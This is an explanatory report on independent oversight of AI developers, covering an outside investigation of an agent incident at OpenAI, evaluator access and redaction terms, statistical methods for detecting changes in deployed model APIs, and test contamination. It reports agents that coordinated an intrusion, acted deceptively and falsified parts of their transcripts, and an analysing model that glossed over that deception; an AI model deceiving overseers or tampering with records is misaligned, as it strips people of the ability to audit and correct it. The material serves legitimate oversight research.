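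The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, over three visits. During the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a much broader set for the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. If the investigation had ended on schedule, they would have seen less than a quarter of those transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but the episode shows how much an investigation can depend on the company's first selection of evidence.

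The evaluators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. However, the evaluators could not search the company's systems themselves and had to request data from OpenAI. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

#### Using AI to read the evidence

Many transcripts were too long for anyone to read in the time available, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate that this used about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to understand or check. One agent missed a lot of data when preparing an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

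GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents involved were copies of it, and most of the others were copies of the deactivated model. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. They noticed no deliberate lies, but were not confident they would have caught any.

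These are serious weaknesses, and the investigators say they are less sure of their findings than they would be for a simpler incident. They also say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. Having only people read a small sample might have been more reliable, but they could easily have missed how hundreds of agents coordinated.

The investigators estimate that their records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications the investigators found were obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect.

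#### What the investigation left out

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models were involved, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. The last question, which OpenAI requested, was whether the nature of the ExploitGym exercise had contributed to the behaviour.

A day before the agreement, METR had published a more ambitious plan for investigating such incidents. Under that plan, investigators would ask whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreed scope covered none of these questions, and the investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry or plans to fix the problem. As a result, readers can learn a lot from their report about what happened in July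 but little about whether it could happen again.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had contained more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also corrected the report and revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI.

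Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted the report. The concern is reasonable, since no law required OpenAI to let them in. They stand by their substantive claims, but readers cannot tell how much the concern changed the report.

#### A second project at OpenAI

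METR and Redwood each had another researcher at OpenAI that summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how the two researchers tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents from 21 July to 11 August. They could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they had to use company devices that never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses, and OpenAI later said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards.

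OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not reveal whether OpenAI had redacted anything from that summary, and they had not verified the fixes. The exercise probably made OpenAI's systems safer, but it did much less to give outsiders a reason to trust them, because the details and the evidence of the fixes stayed inside the company.

### Who controls what evaluators publish?

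In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

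Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

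Neither reply fully contradicts the Reuters report. Anthropic disputed the description of "all" its discussions, so it may fit some of them. A company can still remove the most important paragraph of a report without approving the full text. However, OpenAI's promise about disclosing redactions would improve on the monitoring exercise, where METR and Redwood had no such right.

The companies worried most that evaluators would take valuable information to rivals. According to Reuters, the companies discussed having employees observe embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. The second measure would have a downside for the public, because people who have seen several companies from the inside are best able to notice when one is unusually careless.

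Evaluators have their own safeguards against leaks. METR (2026) describes sorting information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation. But companies still have reason to worry about their secrets, because attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

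### METR's October proposal

On 14 October, METR proposed its own terms. Reuters reports that METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. The interviews need to be private because an employee is unlikely to describe a skipped safety test while a manager is listening.

METR wants to use this access to study alignment, control and the acceleration of AI research. For alignment, it would examine internal incidents and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. For control, it would study whether a company would catch its own agents before they could do serious harm. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that independent experimenters should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

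Under METR's approach, companies can still redact material, but the evaluator can tell readers whether they have done so and whether the findings depend significantly on what is missing. This is a sensible compromise, because readers can give a conclusion less weight if they know that an important part of the argument is missing.

Other researchers had already made similar demands. More than 200 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

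### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October as part of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. Those in the third have similar publication rights, and also have access much like an employee's. METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first. Faculty, the Accenture business, is also due to work as an evaluator, and Anthropic was in talks with others, including Hugging Face.

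OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for a first phase of work by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. The table lists the terms of both companies' arrangements.

| Arrangement | Staff and duration | Scope | Materials | Contact with staff | Publication and redaction |
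|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR (third tier) | Six people; the study of AI research ran from 12 August to 29 October | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk assessors have; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Interviews during the study of AI research | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
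| Anthropic and SecureBio (first tier) | Unclear | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | More limited than METR's | Unclear | Anthropic must approve publication |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, checkpoints and training data; test results; records of changes to training; flagged behaviour | Approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
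| OpenAI and METR | Unclear | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records | Unclear | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks; a further eight or so intended in early 2027 | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents | Approved researchers | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
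| OpenAI and Goodfire | Unclear | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal workings of models | Unclear | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. This stage of training is important because a badly designed reward can teach the model to cheat. METR's part of the OpenAI programme covers only one reinforcement learning run, but METR can set its own priorities within it.

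### Anthropic's terms in practice

Anthropic's agreement with METR is more generous on paper. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the company can redact only in limited areas, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

METR's first reports from this work show that redactions can still remove a lot. In its November review of the risk report, METR writes that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the limits announced in October allow. The project began in August, so it may have been under older terms. METR also writes that Anthropic redacted parts of METR's main study of AI research at the company, including some of the findings that most informed the study's conclusions about risk. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards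 Potential RSI in 2027*, the redacted material included METR's analysis of what might slow further acceleration.

That is a considerable loss, because if AI is speeding up its own development, readers need to know whether the process is likely to run into limits. Outsiders have METR's conclusion on this point but not all of its evidence. Still, METR published a conclusion that was uncomfortable for Anthropic and could tell readers that important evidence was missing. Its earlier agreements gave it less freedom to do either.

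The size of the team is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right that they cannot examine everything, but METR's work on AI research shows that a small team can investigate one important question in depth.

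### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI's programme drew more criticism, largely because Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Von Arx complained that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read staff Slack messages. An evaluator who can read such messages may learn that engineers are worried about a problem well before it appears in a formal report.

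thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but agreed that the access fell well short of an employee's. He also noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is probably the most important omission, because it is one of the main things an embedded evaluator can check and an ordinary tester cannot. OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October.

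#### Talking to employees

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish information based on conversations with employees only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides a formal "attestation", a statement confirming the fact. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that the team cut a safety test short, Apollo may have to ask OpenAI to confirm this before publishing it.

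The rule has a legitimate purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But it also gives the company advance notice of what its staff have been telling evaluators, and a chance to withhold confirmation. Apollo has some protection, because if OpenAI declines to provide an attestation, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions. It can also explain how redactions affect them.

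OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. The stated reason, as thezvi paraphrases it, was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, and outsiders cannot judge without knowing what the three shared. Even a justified dismissal could make other employees more cautious with evaluators.

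All three former employees criticised the new programme. Korbak said Altman's promise was an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that during his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. Their dispute with OpenAI gives them a reason to be critical, but they knew more about its dealings with evaluators than most of its critics.

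#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation currently had no standards, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It added that the assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors were receiving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

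There is some truth in this defence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes outside assessment as relatively new and says that its member companies want different things from it. A narrow scope can also be useful, because an evaluator can more easily find evidence against specific claims than against a general claim that a company is safe. Apollo has four specific claims to test: that training did not encourage the model to subvert its developer's control, that strong tests do not draw out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

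But the lack of standards does not explain why OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised. Even without an industry standard, OpenAI could have used an obvious comparison, its employees' access to Slack and to their colleagues. It also had METR's proposal from the previous month, and a rival had already given METR nearly as much access as its own risk assessors had.

Cotra's argument about evidence suggests that companies should disclose more when standards are missing. She thinks it is premature to speak of "verifying" and "auditing" safety, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An accountant can give a short opinion on a company's books because other accountants know which rules the company applied. A short opinion from an AI evaluator carries less information, so other researchers need to see the evidence to judge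 whether they would have reached the same conclusion. On that view, the restriction on Transluce is especially harmful, because the models it cannot discuss publicly are the ones that nobody outside OpenAI can test.

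## Monitoring deployed models from outside

Once a company releases a model, anyone with an account can test it. An outsider can send it the same questions every week for a year and publish the results without giving the company a draft to redact. This monitoring is more independent than embedded evaluation but much shallower. It matters because a service can change after an evaluator has reported on it.

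### What can change without notice

A provider can change an AI product overnight without changing its name. It can update the model's weights, give it new tools, rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation), adjust the filters that block some requests and answers, or move the model to different computers.

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes, which The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes in detail. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to reduce delays. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been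 idle for an hour, which made the model forgetful. On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, and later tests showed a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April.

None of the three affected the API. Someone who had monitored Claude through the API all spring would have missed them, even while programmers struggled with the product. A monitor therefore has to test the product people use, with the settings they use.

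Some changes to deployed models are accidents or sabotage. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. It also mentions three incidents that year in which Grok on X ran with an altered system prompt because of rogue employees or bad updates.

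A reseller can also charge customers for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identifies 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. An audit of three of them found widespread differences from the official services and signs that some endpoints (the addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) were not running the advertised model.

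### A monitoring loop

Suppose the bank wants to know whether its loan-screening model has changed. It, or an outsider working for many banks, could do the following:

1. Fix a set of prompts that resemble real loan applications, along with the settings and the rule for marking answers. Most of the prompts should stay private, because a provider that recognises them can give them special treatment.
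2. Record a baseline. This means sending each prompt several times, since a model's answers vary, and storing the full answers with the date and version name.
3. Send the same prompts on a schedule, from an ordinary customer's account.
4. Test for a difference, using a threshold chosen in advance.
5. Investigate any alarm by repeating the test, checking the monitoring software for faults and asking the provider what changed.
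6. Publish the results, including the weeks in which nothing happened. A monitor that publishes only alarms makes a service look less stable than it is.

The fixed prompts matter most because scores from different tests are hard to compare. During the Claude dispute, some users cited falling benchmark scores as proof of decline. According to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*, the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different sets of tests, and saw only small differences where the sets overlapped. The product had got worse, but those scores were poor evidence of it.

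### Testing whether two endpoints give the same answers

A pass rate can stay the same while the answers change. A tester may therefore want to compare the full distribution of answers from two endpoints, such as a reseller's copy and the original, or one service in March and again in June. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt, each possible answer is as likely from one endpoint as from the other.

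The tester collects several answers to each prompt from both endpoints. To measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are, the tester lines them up and counts the positions at which they have the same character. The distance between endpoints A and B is then:

*average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B*

If both endpoints serve the same model, answers from A should resemble answers from B as closely as they resemble other answers from A, so the distance between the two sets of answers should be near zero. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy.

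Even identical endpoints will rarely give a distance of exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large a distance chance could produce. One way is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, and calculate the distance between the groups, repeating the split and calculation perhaps 1,000 times. If 20 of the 1,000 random splits give a distance at least as large as the original distance, the p-value is 0.02, and a test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that the endpoints are the same.

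In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected a change about three times in four. The changes included watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text, and quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. The test detected the mildest quantisation much less often.

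Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, using Meta's published weights as a trustworthy reference. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. A difference doesn't prove dishonesty, since a provider can also get a setting wrong. However, only two of the nine providers had disclosed any optimisation that would change the answers. Liang co-founded one of those two, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers declared this interest and published their code, so others can repeat the test.

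Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, had less success with the same method, which detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing on quantised models. Asking the models for their own size or precision produced correct details less than 5% of the time.

### Tests cheap enough to run every hour

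Running a one-dollar audit every hour on a single endpoint costs thousands of dollars a year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper method for services that report the probability of each candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word). They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because the server processes many customers' requests together. The researchers therefore average them over several requests, compare the averages from two periods, and use random reshuffling to judge whether the difference could be due to chance.

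To measure accuracy, they made 290 altered versions of five open models, some with tiny changes. They report the AUC, the chance that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their method had an AUC of 0.915, and hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year. Gao and colleagues' test had an AUC of 0.670 and would cost $146 a year, while a set of algebra questions had an AUC of 0.878 and would cost $332.

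They also monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They had no independent record of what had changed, so some of the 37 may be false alarms. The method is also limited because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported the probabilities.

The 2026 study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues avoids this limitation by using prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two words first. With the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at its minimum, a model normally gives the same first word every time. On these "border inputs" it alternates between the two, and even a tiny change to the weights tends to make it give only one of them. The tester finds border inputs by trying many short random prompts three times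 each and keeping those that produce more than one answer.

Monitoring then uses five such prompts and collects three answers to each. Using several prompts matters because three answers to an evenly balanced prompt will all be the same a quarter of the time by chance. Chauvin and colleagues followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog directly confirmed one of these changes, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model.

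*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for customers of resellers to check whether they are getting the model they were promised. When asked to pick a random number from a list, each model picks some numbers more often than others, and which numbers these are differs between models. The researchers ask an endpoint five such questions 50 times each and compare the answers with 5,000 stored answers from a trusted source. They tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 current models for another and detected most substitutions easily, even between models in the same family.

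| Test | What the service must provide | Requests per check | Reported accuracy | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text | 25 prompts, about 10 answers each | Median power of 77.4% | Under $1 per audit |
| Log-probability tracking | Text and probabilities | 1 prompt, 10 answers | AUC of 0.915 | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| Border inputs | Text at minimum temperature | 5 prompts, 3 answers each | AUC of 0.9 | $2.20 a year, hourly |
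| Miao and colleagues | Text | 5 prompts, 50 answers each | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four claimed models | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit |

The researchers tested different models and different changes, so the rows are not a ranking. Miao and colleagues had the easiest task, because two separate models differ more than a model and its quantised copy.

### How many prompts does a monitor need?

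These tests detect that something has changed, but the bank mostly cares whether the model has got worse at its job. Suppose its monitor runs 500 loan prompts in each period, and the pass rate falls from 90% to 86%. The average pass rate is 88%, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.88 × 0.12 × 2/500), or about 2.06 percentage points. Dividing the four-point fall by this gives a z-score of about 1.95, just short of the 1.96 required for significance in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

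The result just misses the threshold. If the true fall is four points, which is a 40% increase in errors, the bank would fail to detect it about half the time because of chance variation. The bank needs about 1,030 prompts per period to detect a fall of this size with 80% power, and about 3,800 to detect a fall of two points. Comparing the results prompt by prompt can reduce these numbers because it removes the variation that comes from some prompts being harder than others.

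Repeated testing creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If nothing changes and the bank runs an independent test at the 5% level each week, it has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^52) and should expect two or three. Hourly tests at the same level would have produced over 200 false alarms a day across the 189 endpoints in the log-probability study, so the researchers flagged only changes at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation.

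The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by 52 and raise an alarm only when the p-value is below about 0.001. This keeps the risk of a false alarm to 5% over the year. But with 500 prompts a week, the bank would have only about a 9% chance of detecting the four-point fall in any one week. Raising that chance back to 80% would take nearly 2,300 prompts a week.

A sequential test uses the evidence more efficiently because it accumulates results from week to week. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes one based on betting. In a simple version, the bank knows from a large baseline that the model fails 10% of prompts. The bank starts with an imaginary stake of 1, multiplying it by 14/10 after each failure and by 86/90 after each pass. The gains and losses cancel out on average if the failure rate is still 10%,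 but the stake tends to grow if the rate has risen to 14%.

The bank raises an alarm if the stake ever reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the chance of an alarm is at most one in 20, however often the bank checks and however long it continues. At a failure rate of 14%, the stake takes about 375 prompts on average to reach 20.

However, the stake usually shrinks while the model stays the same, so after several quiet months it would take a long time to recover. The bank can avoid this by dividing its stake among 52 bets and starting one each week. A bet that starts just as the model gets worse must then grow 1,040-fold to trigger the alarm on its own, which takes about 870 prompts, or less than two weeks of testing. The method would do less well in practice, because a bank would not know the exact baseline or the size of the fall in advance.

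Richter and colleagues deal with the second problem by training a small neural network on earlier results to choose the bets. They used further training to undo the safety training of three open models, then tested whether their method detected the increase in toxic answers. It detected even the least altered versions of one model nearly 80% of the time, using at most 2,000 samples, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the betting approach to auditors who choose each new prompt based on earlier answers.

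### After the alarm

A failed test doesn't prove that the model was swapped. Miao and colleagues found that their test could reject an endpoint serving the same model if a setting had changed, and for some models a minor change was enough. A reseller accused of fraud might therefore only have added its own system prompt.

Outsiders can have good evidence that something about a deployed model has changed, but only the provider can confirm what, and it may not want to. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes in 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

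A dishonest provider can also try to evade the monitor. It might recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, or use the cheap model for only a small share of requests, so that the answers overall stay close to the genuine model's. Cai and colleagues see a possible solution in secure hardware that proves which model ran, but providers would have to install it. Until then, monitors can make cheating harder by changing some of their prompts and sending them from accounts that look like ordinary customers'.

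### What queries cannot reveal

Even perfect monitoring from outside shows only how a model responds to the prompts the monitor sends. A bank that monitors a model has to guess what its staff and customers will type, and the model may behave better than usual if it recognises a test. No affordable number of prompts will reliably reveal a harm that occurs once in a million conversations. Outside monitors also can't query models that a company keeps for its own use.

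Records of real use can fill part of this gap. Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD analysed thousands of her Claude sessions and concluded that the model had been reasoning less deeply since the start of 2026, according to Techzine. Such records could show a problem that a fixed set of prompts might miss. However, her tasks may also have changed over those months, and one customer's records are weak evidence about other customers.

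The provider has all its users' conversation records. If it let researchers study a sample, they could find out, for example, how often people ask a general chatbot about drug doses and how often its answers are wrong. Those conversations are private, so the provider would have to remove identifying details or let researchers run approved analyses without reading the text. Chauvin and colleagues used a public collection of real conversations to imitate ordinary traffic, but such collections cannot show how people use a particular hospital's system.

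Incident reports cover harms that have already happened. They are useful for finding rare failures, because millions of users will encounter problems that a test of 500 prompts would miss. Evaluators can't calculate a failure rate from them, since many people who suffer harm never report it and nobody knows how many conversations went well. In the Claude Code case, complaints led Anthropic to the faults, but this took weeks because each change had affected different users at different times and, according to The Decoder, the decline was at first hard to distinguish from normal variation.

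People can disclose a flaw before it causes any harm. For example, someone who finds a way to make a model leak patient records tells the developer privately, provides the version, settings and prompts needed to reproduce the problem, and publishes after the developer has had time to fix it. This practice is long established in computer security, but it works less well for AI because a flaw may affect several companies' models and a developer often can't remove it with a simple patch.

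CAISI had early access in July 2025 to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software for its user, and kept attacking it after its public release. According to OpenAI's account that September, CAISI found two security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI at first thought its other defences made the flaws useless, but CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. The attack took skilled people who could adapt to what they learned, so a fixed set of prompts run weekly would probably never have found it.

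CAISI had an agreement with OpenAI, but most researchers don't have one. The legal threats and lost access described in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* discourage the testing that flaw disclosure depends on, because finding a weakness in a safeguard requires trying to get past it. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which are developer promises or government rules that protect researchers who test in good faith. They would protect only testers who follow established best practices, and would avoid leaving a gap in liability. These limits are sensible, because someone who finds leaked patient records and posts them online should still be held responsible. But the rules would have to be clear in advance, or cautious researchers would still avoid testing.

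### When a finding should expire

If a service can change at any time, an evaluator's conclusion needs to state the conditions under which it holds. Brundage and colleagues propose that every certification list these conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the model. The certification should also define which changes are big enough to require a new evaluation. After such a change, the certification should lose its full status until the auditor has reviewed it.

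For the hospital, a finding might cover the use of one version of a model to summarise patient records, with its filters on and no access to the web. If the provider then added web search, the finding would lapse even if nobody had yet seen a bad summary. The hospital would know it was relying on an untested system and could have staff check the summaries until the review was complete.

Brundage and colleagues suggest checking different conclusions at different intervals. They would have slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, examined once or twice a year, and each new release or serious incident reviewed separately. Automated monitoring would cover the API's behaviour continuously. They point to aviation, where an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

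Deciding which changes should invalidate a finding is the hard part, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on this yet. The log-probability test can detect a single step of further training, so if every detectable change invalidated a finding, many findings would expire before anyone had used them. Richter and colleagues' test has an adjustable tolerance, so an auditor could ignore small shifts in behaviour. But a shift that is small on average can be large in the few conversations that matter most, such as those about drug overdoses, and the auditor would need a separate, stricter tolerance for these.

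Validity conditions are also useful only if somebody notices when they are no longer met. An outside monitor can watch the public API, but only the developer knows when it has switched off a safeguard for internal use. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors about changes in advance, which relies on the companies' honesty. They also allow for certifications with a fixed end date. An end date is imprecise, since a finding may become false the day after publication or remain true for years, but the certification expires even if the developer doesn't disclose a change.

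## Private tests and how to run them securely

The bank's weekly monitor works only if the provider doesn't recognise the prompts, yet the bank sends them to the provider every time it runs the test. All evaluators of closed models face some version of this problem. If they publish a test or let a developer see it, the next model may learn the answers, but if they keep it secret, nobody else can easily check whether the questions are any good. Developers also need to protect their models' weights, because anyone who obtains the weights can copy the model.

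### How questions get into training data

Contamination, the presence of test items or answers in training data, raises a model's score without making the model more capable. It often happens by accident, because developers train on huge collections of web pages and many published tests are on the web. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence from Xu and colleagues that tests had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that contamination inflates scores more in larger models.

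Evaluators can leak a test by using it. When a researcher sends the questions to a chatbot whose terms allow the company to train on conversations, the company receives the test. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey by Balloccu and colleagues, who found that 42% of the papers they reviewed may have exposed test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way, about 4.7 million items from 263 tests in total. That doesn't prove OpenAI trained on the items, but outsiders can't rule it out.

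Contamination is also hard to detect afterwards. Testers can ask a model to complete a question from its opening words, or to pick the original wording from several paraphrases. But a model that learned a question in English may be able to answer a translation that never appeared in its training data. Rajore and colleagues conclude that no existing technique is foolproof and that evaluators should prevent leaks.

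### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, keeps unpublished. A specialist typically needs several hours to solve one, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* discloses that OpenAI supports the project. In January 2025, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions. It said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on these and had no access to a set held back for independent checks.

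The test was therefore secret from the public and from OpenAI's competitors, but largely open to OpenAI, which funded it. The withheld problems offer some protection, because Epoch would have reason to suspect contamination if an OpenAI model did much better on the problems the company had than on equally hard withheld ones. But with only 50 withheld problems, the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so Epoch could reliably detect only a large gap.

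The other difficulty came to light in May 2026, when Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June, more than 15 months after finishing the main part of the collection in February 2025. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of problems and left 338 in the collection. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to systems-analysis.ru.

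Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. The errors therefore mattered little to someone who only wanted to know which model was best, but they misled anyone using the scores to judge whether models had reached a particular level of ability, because the scores were too low. For a dangerous ability, underestimating is worse than overestimating.

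Secrecy probably delayed the discovery of the errors. When a test is public, people who get a different answer from the official one can complain, and others can check who is right. But it would be unfair to blame secrecy for all of the delay, because few people can check problems this hard, and Epoch's review relied on AI to help find the errors. Epoch also published the error rate, which the owner of a private test could easily have kept to itself.

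### Who sees what

An evaluator with a secret test and a developer with a secret model can proceed in three main ways.

| Arrangement | What the developer sees | What the evaluator sees | Whom they must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator queries the developer's API | The questions and the model's answers | The answers, but not the model | The developer, to leave the questions out of training and supply the right model |
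| The developer runs the evaluator's test | The questions, the answers and usually the marking scheme | Whatever the developer reports | The developer, for everything |
| Both submit to a neutral environment | The agreed results | The agreed results, perhaps with the answers | Whoever runs the environment, or the maker of its hardware |

The first arrangement is the usual one for pre-release tests. It is the most flexible of the three because the evaluator can read each answer and decide what to ask next. Developers often promise by contract not to log the questions. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, accept that such promises have long kept test prompts confidential, but warn that questions could still be used in later training by mistake.

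The second arrangement is the easiest for the developer, whose engineers already have the computers and know the model. But it gives the evaluator the least reason to believe the score, because the developer could train on the questions, run the test several times or make a mistake that nobody outside would notice.

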